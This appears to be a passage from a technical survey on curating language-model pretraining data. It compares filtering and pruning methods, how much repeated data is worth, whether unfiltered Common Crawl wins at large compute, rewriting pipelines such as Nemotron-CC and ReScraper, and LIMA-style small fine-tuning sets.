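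The ranking changed when Marion and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on six tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Selecting data by EL2N, the score based on early prediction errors, had never improved perplexity over the full dataset, but it gave the highest accuracy on all six tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, the model trained on 30% of the data, selected by EL2N, scored 68.6%, compared with 65.4% without pruning and at most 66.7% with perplexity pruning. On several of the other tasks, the differences were within the noise.

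In DCLM's later comparison of scoring methods, keeping low-perplexity text helped, but the fastText classifier helped more. The comparison measured perplexity with a model trained on curated text and kept the text with the lowest perplexity, so it does not show whether keeping the middle range would have worked better.

### What the successful cases have in common

One condition for removing most of the data without loss is that the data is redundant. Freese and Theunissen could remove about 90% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with almost no loss of accuracy, but only about 40% of CIFAR-10. Even less of ImageNet could be removed, perhaps because its makers had already selected the images carefully. Raw web text is much more redundant than any of these, but earlier cleaning can remove that redundancy. In DCLM, adding semantic deduplication after ordinary deduplication did not improve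 the score.

Another condition is that the pool contains harmful or useless text that the score can identify. A plausible method may fail to identify it. PageRank failed in the DCLM tests, and global deduplication kept the worse part of an old FineWeb crawl.

The successful pretraining cases also compare runs of equal length. Much of the pruning literature trains on the smaller dataset for the same number of epochs, so the pruned model gets fewer training steps. Sorscher and colleagues found that accuracy often rose when they gave the pruned model as many steps as the full one. Matching the steps removes the saving in compute, but the gain leveled off before the pruned run reached the length of the full run, so a shorter run could keep some of the saving.

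Finally, the selected text needs to resemble what the tests measure. FineWeb-Edu saves the most tokens on MMLU, and its developers chose the threshold partly to limit the drop in HellaSwag scores. The dataset did less well on CORE, which covers a wider range of tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7 on CORE, compared with 44.1 for one trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline. Doubling the training tokens raised the FineWeb-Edu score only to 41.9. The two datasets also differ in extraction and deduplication, so the quality filters may not explain the whole gap.

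## Does filtering still pay as computing power grows?

A filter that leaves plenty of text for one training run can leave too little for a larger one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only about 3%. Even at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need more than five times the text in DCLM-Baseline. Its developer would then have to repeat the filtered text, loosen the filter or find more text, for instance by rewriting discarded pages.

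### What is repeated text worth?

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly on subsets of C4 that they repeated up to 1,500 times. Repeating the data a few times did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

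Their formula for longer repetition assumes that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction $\delta$ less than the pass before. If training repeats $U$ unique tokens $R$ times after the first pass, their total worth is

$$U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \dots + (1-\delta)^R U.$$

For small $\delta$, this sum is close to

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right), \qquad R^* = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

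$D'$ is the number of unique tokens that would have been equally useful in a single pass. Fitting the formula to 182 runs gave $R^* \approx 15.4$, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. With this constant, repeated text has the following worth:

| Epochs | Worth in unique tokens | Average value per token, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 93% |
| 10 | 7.8 × U | 78% |
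| 40 | 15.2 × U | 38% |
| No limit | 16.4 × U | Falls toward 0 |

The formula also shows how a filter's advantage shrinks as training gets longer. Suppose a pool holds 10 trillion tokens and a filter keeps 1 trillion. The last column below shows how many average pool tokens one filtered token must be worth for the filter to break even, assuming both kinds of text lose value at the same rate.

| Training tokens | Worth of the whole pool | Worth of the filtered text | Break-even value of a filtered token |
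|---|---|---|---|
| 1T | 1T | 1T | 1.0 |
| 4T | 4T | 3.7T | 1.1 |
| 10T | 10T | 7.8T | 1.3 |
| 40T | 37.3T | 15.2T | 2.5 |
| 100T | 78.1T | 16.4T | 4.8 |

A decent filter can easily pass the test at 10 trillion training tokens. At 100 trillion, a model trained on the filtered text has seen it 100 times and has almost nothing left to learn from it, while a model trained on the whole pool has seen that pool only ten times.

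These figures are rough. The fitted formula accounts for about 78% of the variation in loss between runs, and it assumes that extra epochs can be useless but never harmful. When fitting it, Muennighoff and colleagues left out outlying runs in which too many epochs or parameters had made the loss rise. Kim and colleagues also saw the loss rise when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens too many times.

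The constant may also depend on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that, in 100-epoch runs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, larger datasets could be repeated more times. If this holds up to trillions of tokens, strict filtering of a huge pool does less damage than the table suggests. The type of model matters too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the same formula to diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, and finds that they benefit more from repeated data.

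Muennighoff and colleagues also tested filters by training 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens. They began with 178 billion tokens of C4 and kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Almost two passes over this quarter gave better results on 19 tasks than a single pass over unfiltered C4. Removing duplicates left 21 billion tokens, and four passes over those did not improve results. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not hurt performance on natural-language tasks. They recommended filtering only noisy datasets and otherwise extending the data by repeating text and adding code.

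### Making repetition less harmful

A model that sees the same text many times starts to memorize it. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking all the model's parameters slightly at every training step. Kim and colleagues found that the usual setting of 0.1 is far too low for repeated data. With 200 million tokens, the best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. At the usual setting, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, but larger models always did better once weight decay was tuned.

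They gained more by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the best combination of these methods would match the standard recipe trained on 5.17 times as much data. They got this figure by extrapolating both approaches to infinite compute from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. More practically, a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

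Fang and colleagues compared a strict filter with a loose one, using stronger weight decay. They trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens and varied how much of that was repeated data. The table gives CORE scores for models trained on DCLM-Baseline.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
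| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With doubled weight decay, ten epochs of training on DCLM-Baseline gave a higher CORE score than one epoch on the tenfold larger RefinedWeb set it was filtered from, and an even larger lead on MMLU. With the usual weight decay, RefinedWeb did better. The strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline also did better in runs with less compute, again with adjusted weight decay.

The result depends on how many tokens the model trains on per parameter. At a higher ratio, DCLM-Baseline could be repeated for more epochs before its score fell to that of unrepeated RefinedWeb. Repetition worsened the loss by similar amounts for C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, so the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline stayed ahead because it started with a better score, not because repetition harmed it less.

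This comparison used only one pass over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect that if data became much scarcer relative to compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat very many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

A developer can also repeat the best documents more often than the others. In another test, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens chosen from 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline that included many near copies. Choosing random groups of copies gave a CORE score of 34.1. Choosing for variety, so that each document appeared about three times, gave 40.4, and allowing up to five copies of the highest-scoring documents and fewer of the others gave 41.2.

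### Should larger runs use looser filters?

The clearest case of a filter that helps at first and harms later comes from models that match images to captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared training on 128 million image–caption pairs with training on only the 10% whose captions fitted best, as scored by an existing model.

After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the filtered set led the unfiltered set by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered set was better. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times. The best share of pairs to keep also grew with longer training. In runs of 32 million examples, keeping 10–20% worked best and 40% worst, but at 640 million the order was reversed.

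To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues model the error after $n$ examples as $y = an^b + d$. The exponent $b$ is negative, and a larger negative value means faster learning. Each repeat of the data moves $b$ closer to zero:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau},$$

where $k$ is the number of times the model has already seen the data and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent. They fit $b$ and $\tau$ for bands of different quality, then calculate which bands to combine for a given amount of training, without training on every combination.

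The crossover at 35 epochs does not apply to text models. Image-text models learn by comparing each image with many captions, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues note that a larger pool could therefore delay the crossover. Their broader conclusion, that developers cannot set a filtering threshold without knowing the training budget, does not depend on the exact figure.

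For language models, looser filters can become better even when no text repeats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which introduced BETR, reports tests of four thresholds on Nemotron-CC. The best share to keep was 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and about 10% at $10^{22}$, and the fitted curves predict 30% at $10^{23}$. The team summarized this as

$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\, C^{0.25},$$

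where $F$ is the percentage of tokens kept and $C$ is the training compute in FLOPs.

No model repeated any text during training, so scarcity cannot explain the trend. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text. Their other results support the idea that model size matters. When they fixed the size at 6.6 billion parameters, longer training raised the best share of data to keep from 3% to 10%, but according to their fit, it would not rise to 30% with less than $10^{24}$ FLOPs of compute.

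How fast filters should loosen is much less certain. On the DCLM version of RefinedWeb, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the predicted best share at $10^{23}$ FLOPs was 10%. Extrapolated far beyond the data, the Nemotron-CC formula reaches 100%, meaning no filter, at about $4\times10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the RefinedWeb formula reaches it at about $10^{30}$. The largest models used to fit either formula were trained with only $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold near 100%.

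### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually perform worse than simple ones that make better use of computation.

They measured the lowest loss that a dataset could give with any model size and any length of training. Their smallest pool was the 670-million-token sample described earlier, which they compared with what each of the five filters left of it. The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and they tuned the weight decay and number of training steps for each. The loss is an average over held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (synthetic textbooks and articles).

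The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets at low compute but the best at high compute. Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on it than on RefinedWeb or the output of the three single-rule filters, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of the five filtered datasets, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach that point. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

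This result is more convincing because the order was the same on all three held-out texts, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered. Loss on raw web pages alone would favor a model trained on raw web pages. Even the English filter did worse than no filter, although the held-out text is in English and the filter had removed 72% of the tokens.

One comparison put the filter at a disadvantage because DCLM-Baseline kept only about 14 million tokens of the smallest pool, far too few for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million filtered tokens, about as many as the filter would keep from a pool seven times larger. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

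### Adding junk on purpose

The team then added two kinds of junk to the same pool. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was new Common Crawl documents with all their words in random order. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as text from the original pool.

Random strings and shuffled documents both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. For larger models, random strings did less damage, and a 20% dose seemed to help slightly. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled text except the most extreme one gave a lower loss than the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens.

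Shuffling destroys a page's grammar but keeps its words, so a model can still learn from a shuffled page about France that "Paris" and "capital" belong together. The extra pages also came from outside the original pool. Without them, training repeated the same 670 million tokens more often, so the experiment partly shows that damaged new text can help more than another pass over old text.

The junk did lasting harm to predictions at the start of documents. A model cannot tell whether a document is shuffled before seeing any of it, so the model trained on a mixture with twice as much shuffled text as original text lost its advantage when the team measured loss only on the first token. This hardly matters in ordinary use, where the model usually already has some text.

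### Why junk might stop hurting

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which useful text and junk are separate prediction tasks, and each task needs some of the model's capacity. The model is a matrix that turns inputs into predictions. Its rank $r$ limits how many independent patterns it can represent, much as the number of parameters limits a language model. If inputs from different tasks never overlap, the lowest possible error is

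$$\text{noise} + \sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure the strength of the patterns in the combined data, from strongest to weakest.

Suppose junk text contributes a pattern of strength 3 and useful text contributes a pattern of strength 2. A rank-1 model minimizes its error by learning the junk pattern, which leaves an error of $2^2=4$ from the useful one. If the junk were removed, the model would learn the useful pattern instead. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so filtering doesn't help.

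This matches the difference the experiments found between small and large models. But the argument assumes unlimited data and a linear model, and it shows only that junk can become harmless. It does not explain why shuffled text lowered the loss.

Text with wrong answers is a different problem, because extra capacity does not help a model choose between two contradictory statements. A second calculation covers this case. It treats a prediction as a vote among similar training examples, and $p$ is the share of that vote for the right answer. If a filter keeps wrong examples at $\rho$ times the rate at which it keeps right ones, it lowers the loss by

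$$-\ln\left(p + (1-p)\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the improvement is 0.29 when half the vote is right, but only 0.05 when 90% of it is. The filter does harm when $\rho$ is above 1, which can happen if a very strict filter removes most of the relevant correct examples.

To estimate how common wrong statements are, the team searched Common Crawl for documents that shared rare keywords with MMLU questions. They had GPT-5-mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer.

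| MMLU subject | Supporting documents, on average | Contradicting documents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, although most documents did neither. The check is too narrow to show that this holds across the web, because pages with rare technical terms are probably more accurate than pages on diets or elections. Unfiltered text also includes toxic pages, and average loss may not reveal their effects.

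### How much compute would it take?

With larger pools, models must train longer before filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, using only RefinedWeb as the filter. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook the same model trained on filtered text after about one epoch of the 670-million-token pool, three epochs of a 2-billion-token pool and ten epochs of the 10-billion-token pool. An 80-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook its filtered counterpart on the smallest pool, but never on the largest.

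From these crossing points, the team estimated how much compute the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would need to beat its RefinedWeb version. The answer was about $10^{30}$ FLOPs whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. The paper puts the largest existing pretraining runs near $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, about 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, runs would take five or six years to reach $10^{30}$.

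The agreement between the two calculations gives the estimate less support than it appears to, because they imply very different training runs. From $C \approx 6ND$, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 epochs, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters trained for four. The estimate also extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, a factor of 24,000. It still supports the narrower conclusion that a developer with today's compute should not expect raw Common Crawl to beat data from a filter like RefinedWeb's.

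Small samples are especially poor at showing the effect of duplicates. The smallest pool is about one part in 360,000 of the full one, so a page with 100,000 copies in the full pool would appear in the sample 0.3 times on average, while a model trained on the full pool would train on it 100,000 times per epoch. Mohri and colleagues doubt that duplicates would change their general conclusion, but they could not test this in their experiments. The pool also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text.

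The weight-decay search may have put the filtered datasets at a disadvantage. It stopped at 0.5, whereas Kim and colleagues needed values up to 3.2 for heavily repeated text. Higher learning rates offset much of this difference because they strengthen the effect of weight decay. Still, the filtered datasets went through far more epochs, so a wider search could have helped them most.

Measuring only loss may also obscure which tasks filters help most. On three easy benchmarks, including ARC-Easy and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the team found roughly the same trends as for loss, though noisier. But the models were too small to test usefully on harder exams such as MMLU. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that DCLM's classifier cuts the compute needed for a given score about tenfold on ARC-Easy and almost sixfold on MMLU, but not at all on PIQA, compared with RefinedWeb text without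 a quality filter. Unfiltered text could therefore catch up at very different amounts of compute on different tasks.

Mohri and colleagues tested only existing filters with a fixed cutoff, and kept the same data throughout training. A developer could instead give poor text a low weight, or save the best text for the end. Saving the best text may add little. Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RefinedWeb, then switched to DCLM-Baseline for the last 20% of the run. The CORE score was 41.6, the same as when they mixed the two datasets throughout.

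### Between a strict filter and none

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that these models overfit to repeated data more than dense models do, so filters that force many repeats are less attractive for them.

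The same paper tests five mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and the raw DCLM pool, from entirely filtered to entirely unfiltered. Other things being equal, more unfiltered text worsened results. But a single pass over unfiltered text was better than many passes over strictly filtered text, which supports Mohri and colleagues. The paper concludes that an intermediate filter with some repetition would probably beat both. It also reports signs that dense models trained on at least half unfiltered text deteriorate faster as repetition increases. That would count against repeating the raw pool many times, which one of the two projections to $10^{30}$ FLOPs assumes.

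Some developers look for this middle ground separately in each kind of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that began with 245 billion web pages and kept 97 billion after removing exact copies. The team divided these into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and other languages, then filtered each group with its own rules. For each filter, they weighed the gain in quality against the number of tokens it would remove.

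## Is it better to rewrite poor documents than to delete them?

Most filters keep or delete whole documents, so when a good article contains a few lines of advertising, they either lose the article or keep the advertising. *Recycling the Web* (2025) cites an estimate that developers will use up the stock of internet text between 2026 and 2032, which is a reason to repair pages instead of deleting them. The experiments so far suggest deleting pages with no useful content and rewriting those whose useful content is poorly presented.

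### Ways to repair a page

The smallest repair is to delete lines, as C4 and RefinedWeb did with fixed rules. ProX, a method from 2025, instead has a small language model read each document and write a short program to edit it. The program might delete lines 0 to 74 or replace a string, and ordinary software then runs it. The model writes very little, even for a long page, and any text the program does not mention stays unchanged. The program can still make large mistakes. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a page about a Texas county from which ProX's program deleted every line, including the article.

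WRAP, a 2024 method, uses a medium-sized language model to rephrase web pages in another style, such as that of Wikipedia. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, contrast this with methods that generate new textbooks or stories. A model that rephrases a page can be smaller than one that writes a textbook, because it takes the facts from the page instead of having to supply them from memory.

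These methods usually work on text that an extraction tool has already produced, and they cannot recover what the tool lost. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the extraction tool resiliparse ran together the cells of a table about a business jet, so the country, year of first flight, numbers built and in service, and numbers of crew and passengers became "USA200222522528 - 12". A rewriting model would have to guess where each number ends. Some newer systems therefore extract the text from the whole page themselves.

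### How Nemotron-CC was made

Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines looser filtering with rewriting. Su and colleagues started with 99 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and removed duplicates from the English text. In a sample of 13 snapshots, the usual filtering rules and a perplexity filter removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so the team applied these filters only to low-scoring documents. They report that this did not hurt accuracy.

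They scored the documents with DCLM's classifier and two others built like FineWeb-Edu's scorer, each trained on grades from a different large model. They ranked all the documents by each classifier's scores, split each ranking into 20 bands of about 5%, and assigned each document the highest of its three bands. A plumbing guide in bands 19, 8 and 6 would go into band 19, the top one.

The top band would contain 5% of the documents if the three classifiers always agreed, and 14.3% ($1-0.95^3$) if their rankings were unrelated. It held 12.6% of the tokens, so the classifiers seem to give their top scores to largely different pages, unless the documents in this band are unusually long.

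To measure how useful each band was, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model 70% of the way through training and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, 34% of them from that band. They grouped the bands into five quality levels by their average scores on nine tasks. The highest level contained only the top band, with 553 billion tokens, and the lowest contained the bottom seven, with 402 billion.

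Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, then rewrote text from both ends of the quality scale. The rewriting was meant to remove noise and errors from low-quality documents and to provide new versions of high-quality ones instead of repeating them.

| Original text | New format | Tokens produced |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, 403B tokens | Wikipedia style | 336B |
| High quality, 451B tokens | Wikipedia style | 373B |
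| | Questions and answers | 500B |
| | Extracted knowledge | 304B |
| | List of key facts | 203B |
| | Concise version | 158B |

The team added the questions and answers to the end of the original passage, which means that much of the 500 billion is probably original text. They left the middle levels unchanged because they lacked time and computing resources.

Because the model tended to oversimplify long inputs, the team split documents into segments of at most 512 tokens for the Wikipedia style and 2,000 for the concise version. They also removed outputs shorter than 50 tokens and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".

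The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original and 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A smaller version, Nemotron-CC-HQ, contains only the highest-scoring original text and the questions and answers.

### Results at 1 and 15 trillion tokens

Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The dataset being tested supplied 73% of the tokens, and the rest was the same in every run. "Unique" is their estimate of how much original text would remain after removing near copies from the whole dataset.

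| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3T | 0.2T | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8T | 1.0T | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3T | 4.4T | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1.1T | 0.6T | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full dataset has more than four times as much unique text as DCLM-Baseline and performed about as well. The extra text cannot help much in a training run this short, which uses only 730 billion tokens from the dataset being tested.

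Nemotron-CC-HQ did better than DCLM-Baseline, but the two datasets differ in both selection and format. The gains were large on tests of short factual or commonsense questions: scores rose from 44.1 to 55.8 on CommonsenseQA and from 47.0 to 52.9 on the harder part of ARC. On HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande (another pronoun test) and RACE (reading comprehension), scores differed by less than half a point. Training on many short questions and answers could produce this pattern by teaching either the facts or the format.

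For the longer test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Their averages over ten tests were much closer (64.7 and 64.2), and Llama was slightly ahead on six of the ten. The result shows that the dataset can support a long run, but it is weak evidence about rewriting because the two models' training data differed in many other ways.

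### Choosing a repair for each page

ReScraper is a single model with 0.6 billion parameters that replaces both the extraction tool and the cleaning rules. Its input is all the visible text of a page, with numbered lines. It first lists the lines to remove as boilerplate, then applies one of four operations to the rest:

- Keep the text unchanged.
- Edit it by deleting more lines or parts of lines.
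- Delete the page.
- Rewrite the page.

On a page about house prices in Moncton, Canada, for instance, it removed the menus, a line inviting readers to click on a chart, and the author's request for emails, but left all the other text unchanged.

Yu and colleagues trained ReScraper to imitate three larger or more specialized models. The first extracted each page's main content, and the second, with 27 billion parameters, marked the page to be kept, edited or deleted. The third rewrote pages marked for deletion if they had a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 1 out of 5.

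The cleaning methods were compared on 18 million English pages from the DCLM pool. UltraX, like ProX, writes editing programs, and DataOrchestra sends each piece of text to one of several models. The last three columns give CORE scores for models of three sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Cleaning method | Unique tokens left | 400M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7B | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
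| FineWeb's rules | 5.2B | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0B | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| ProX | 11.8B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| UltraX | 10.8B | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.6B | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 7.4B | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

ReScraper outperforms the next best method by 0.7 to 1.2 points, or 3.8% to 4.7% in relative terms. This held even for the largest model, which made 7.5 passes over ReScraper's text during training.

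The lead at 1.4 billion parameters is probably overestimated, because the team tried several versions of ReScraper and picked the one whose data gave the best CORE score at that size. The other versions scored between 25.4 and 26.6, so some did no better than UltraX. At 400 million parameters, ReScraper averaged 15.4 and UltraX 14.2 over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.4. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the closest competitor at that size, FineWeb's rules, had only one run.

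With 1.4-billion-parameter models, keeping the pages marked for deletion lowered CORE from 27.3 to 25.0, and deleting the pages marked for rewriting lowered it to 25.2. The experiment does not show whether repairing pages is better than keeping only the best tenth, because none of the methods in the table includes a strict quality classifier like DCLM's.

### Reading raw HTML

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) gives a large language model the raw HTML of each page and a written description of useful training data. The model outputs clean text or discards the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

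Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the data. Their loss, measured in bits per byte of text, was up to 12.9% lower than that of models trained on either of the other two datasets. Such comparisons depend on the test text.

Running a large model on the whole web would take too much compute, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. The cascade made the same filtering decision as the large model 94.6% of the time. Its data was better than the large model's, lowering the best loss by another 5.3–9.1% for the two larger model sizes. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, which has 17.1 trillion tokens, about 2.7 times as many as Nemotron-CC.

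FastText and BERT models normally label text rather than write it, so the cascade probably selects pages and passages without rewording them. If so, much of the benefit of running a large model on each page comes from selecting what to keep, and a developer can get that benefit without rewriting.

### More text, cleaner text or borrowed knowledge?

Rewriting poor documents could improve a language model by providing more usable text, making the text cleaner, or passing on knowledge from the model that does the rewriting.

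More text helps mainly in long training runs. It cannot explain much of ReScraper's gain, because without the rewritten pages the 1.4-billion-parameter model would have gone through its data 4.4 times instead of 3.9. By the repetition formula in the previous section, that difference hardly matters. Rewriting could also make new sources usable. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, propose using language models to transform user-generated text that is not on the public web. Private information is one of the main risks of using such text.

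There is better evidence that rewriting helps by making text cleaner than by adding facts. When Yu and colleagues turned off ReScraper's removal of boilerplate lines, the CORE score fell from 27.3 to 22.8, even though nearly twice as much unique text remained. That step only deletes lines, so it cannot add facts. Edits within the main text contributed only about 0.7 points.

When a model rewrites documents, it is hard to rule out that some of the benefit comes from the model's own knowledge. A model that repairs a garbled sentence about photosynthesis relies partly on what it learned about the subject in training. Yu and colleagues describe their result as "weak-to-strong" because a 0.6-billion-parameter model, ReScraper, prepared data for models of up to 2.8 billion. But ReScraper is built on Qwen3-0.6B, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens. The 2.8-billion-parameter model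 was trained on only 56 billion, so the smaller model may well have learned more. In Nemotron-CC, the rewriting model was larger than the models trained on its output. A better test would give the same pages and instructions to several rewriting models that differ in how much they have learned.

### Errors, sameness and cost

A rewriting model can invent or change facts. Such errors may be worse than leaving a page's menu in the text, because junk harms larger models less than contradictions do. Su and colleagues instructed their model to preserve facts and numbers. Yu and colleagues compared ReScraper's rewritten pages with the originals using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning on a scale where identical texts score 1. The pages averaged 0.89, and almost all scored above 0.80. But changing 1939 to 1949 in a long article would barely affect the score, so it doesn't measure factual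 errors.

Text from one model may also be too uniform. In samples of equal length, ReScraper's output had a larger share of distinct three-word and five-word sequences than the output of the other pipelines tested, but only about 11% of ReScraper's text comes from rewriting. The result may not hold for Nemotron-CC, where 30% of the text is synthetic and nearly all of that comes from one model with five prompts.

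Rewriting takes far more compute than scoring. A rewriting model with $N_r$ parameters uses about $2N_r$ operations for each token it reads and $2N_r$ for each token it writes. If the new text is as long as the old, the ratio of rewriting compute to the compute for one training pass over the result is

$$\frac{4N_r}{6N} = \frac{2N_r}{3N}.$$

For a 12-billion-parameter rewriting model and an 8-billion-parameter trained model, the ratio is 1. By the same estimate, all the rewriting for Nemotron-CC took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOPs, about twice the compute of the 1-trillion-token run and a seventh of the compute of the 15-trillion-token run. Rewriting is therefore easier to justify for long runs or for data that will be used to train many models.

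ReScraper is small, but it took 494 GPU-hours to clean the 18 million pages, about twice as many as it took to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, cleaning a trillion tokens would take 28,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 400 for FineWeb-Edu's scorer. Yu and colleagues did not give the other methods the same total compute. ProX needed only 147 GPU-hours, so a developer training a single small model could have used the difference to train for longer.

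Specialized models can make the extraction step much cheaper. In *Pulpie*, Minhas and Nigam (2026) estimate that extracting the text of a billion pages would cost $7,900 with their model and $159,000 with Dripper, the model that ReScraper learned extraction from. The two were almost equally accurate on an extraction test. Pulpie saves time by labeling every block of a page in a single step.

Good new text remains hard to generate. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, warns that producing synthetic pretraining data can be extremely expensive and that methods are even less certain to work for larger models and longer training. It says careful rephrasing can overcome these problems, and offers its own dataset, BeyondWeb, as evidence.

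## How few examples does fine-tuning need?

Fine-tuning can work with far fewer examples than pretraining because the model has already learned most of what it needs. LIMA, a chatbot from 2023, started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Meta had pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth as many. That is too little text to teach a model much chemistry or history, but it can be enough to teach the model to follow a question with a helpful answer instead of another question, as a web page might.

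In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Later results support a weaker version of the hypothesis.

### Results with about a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. They wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions but answers in a uniform style. Perplexity predicted answer quality poorly, so they picked the final model by hand from versions saved between the 5th and 10th passes over the data.

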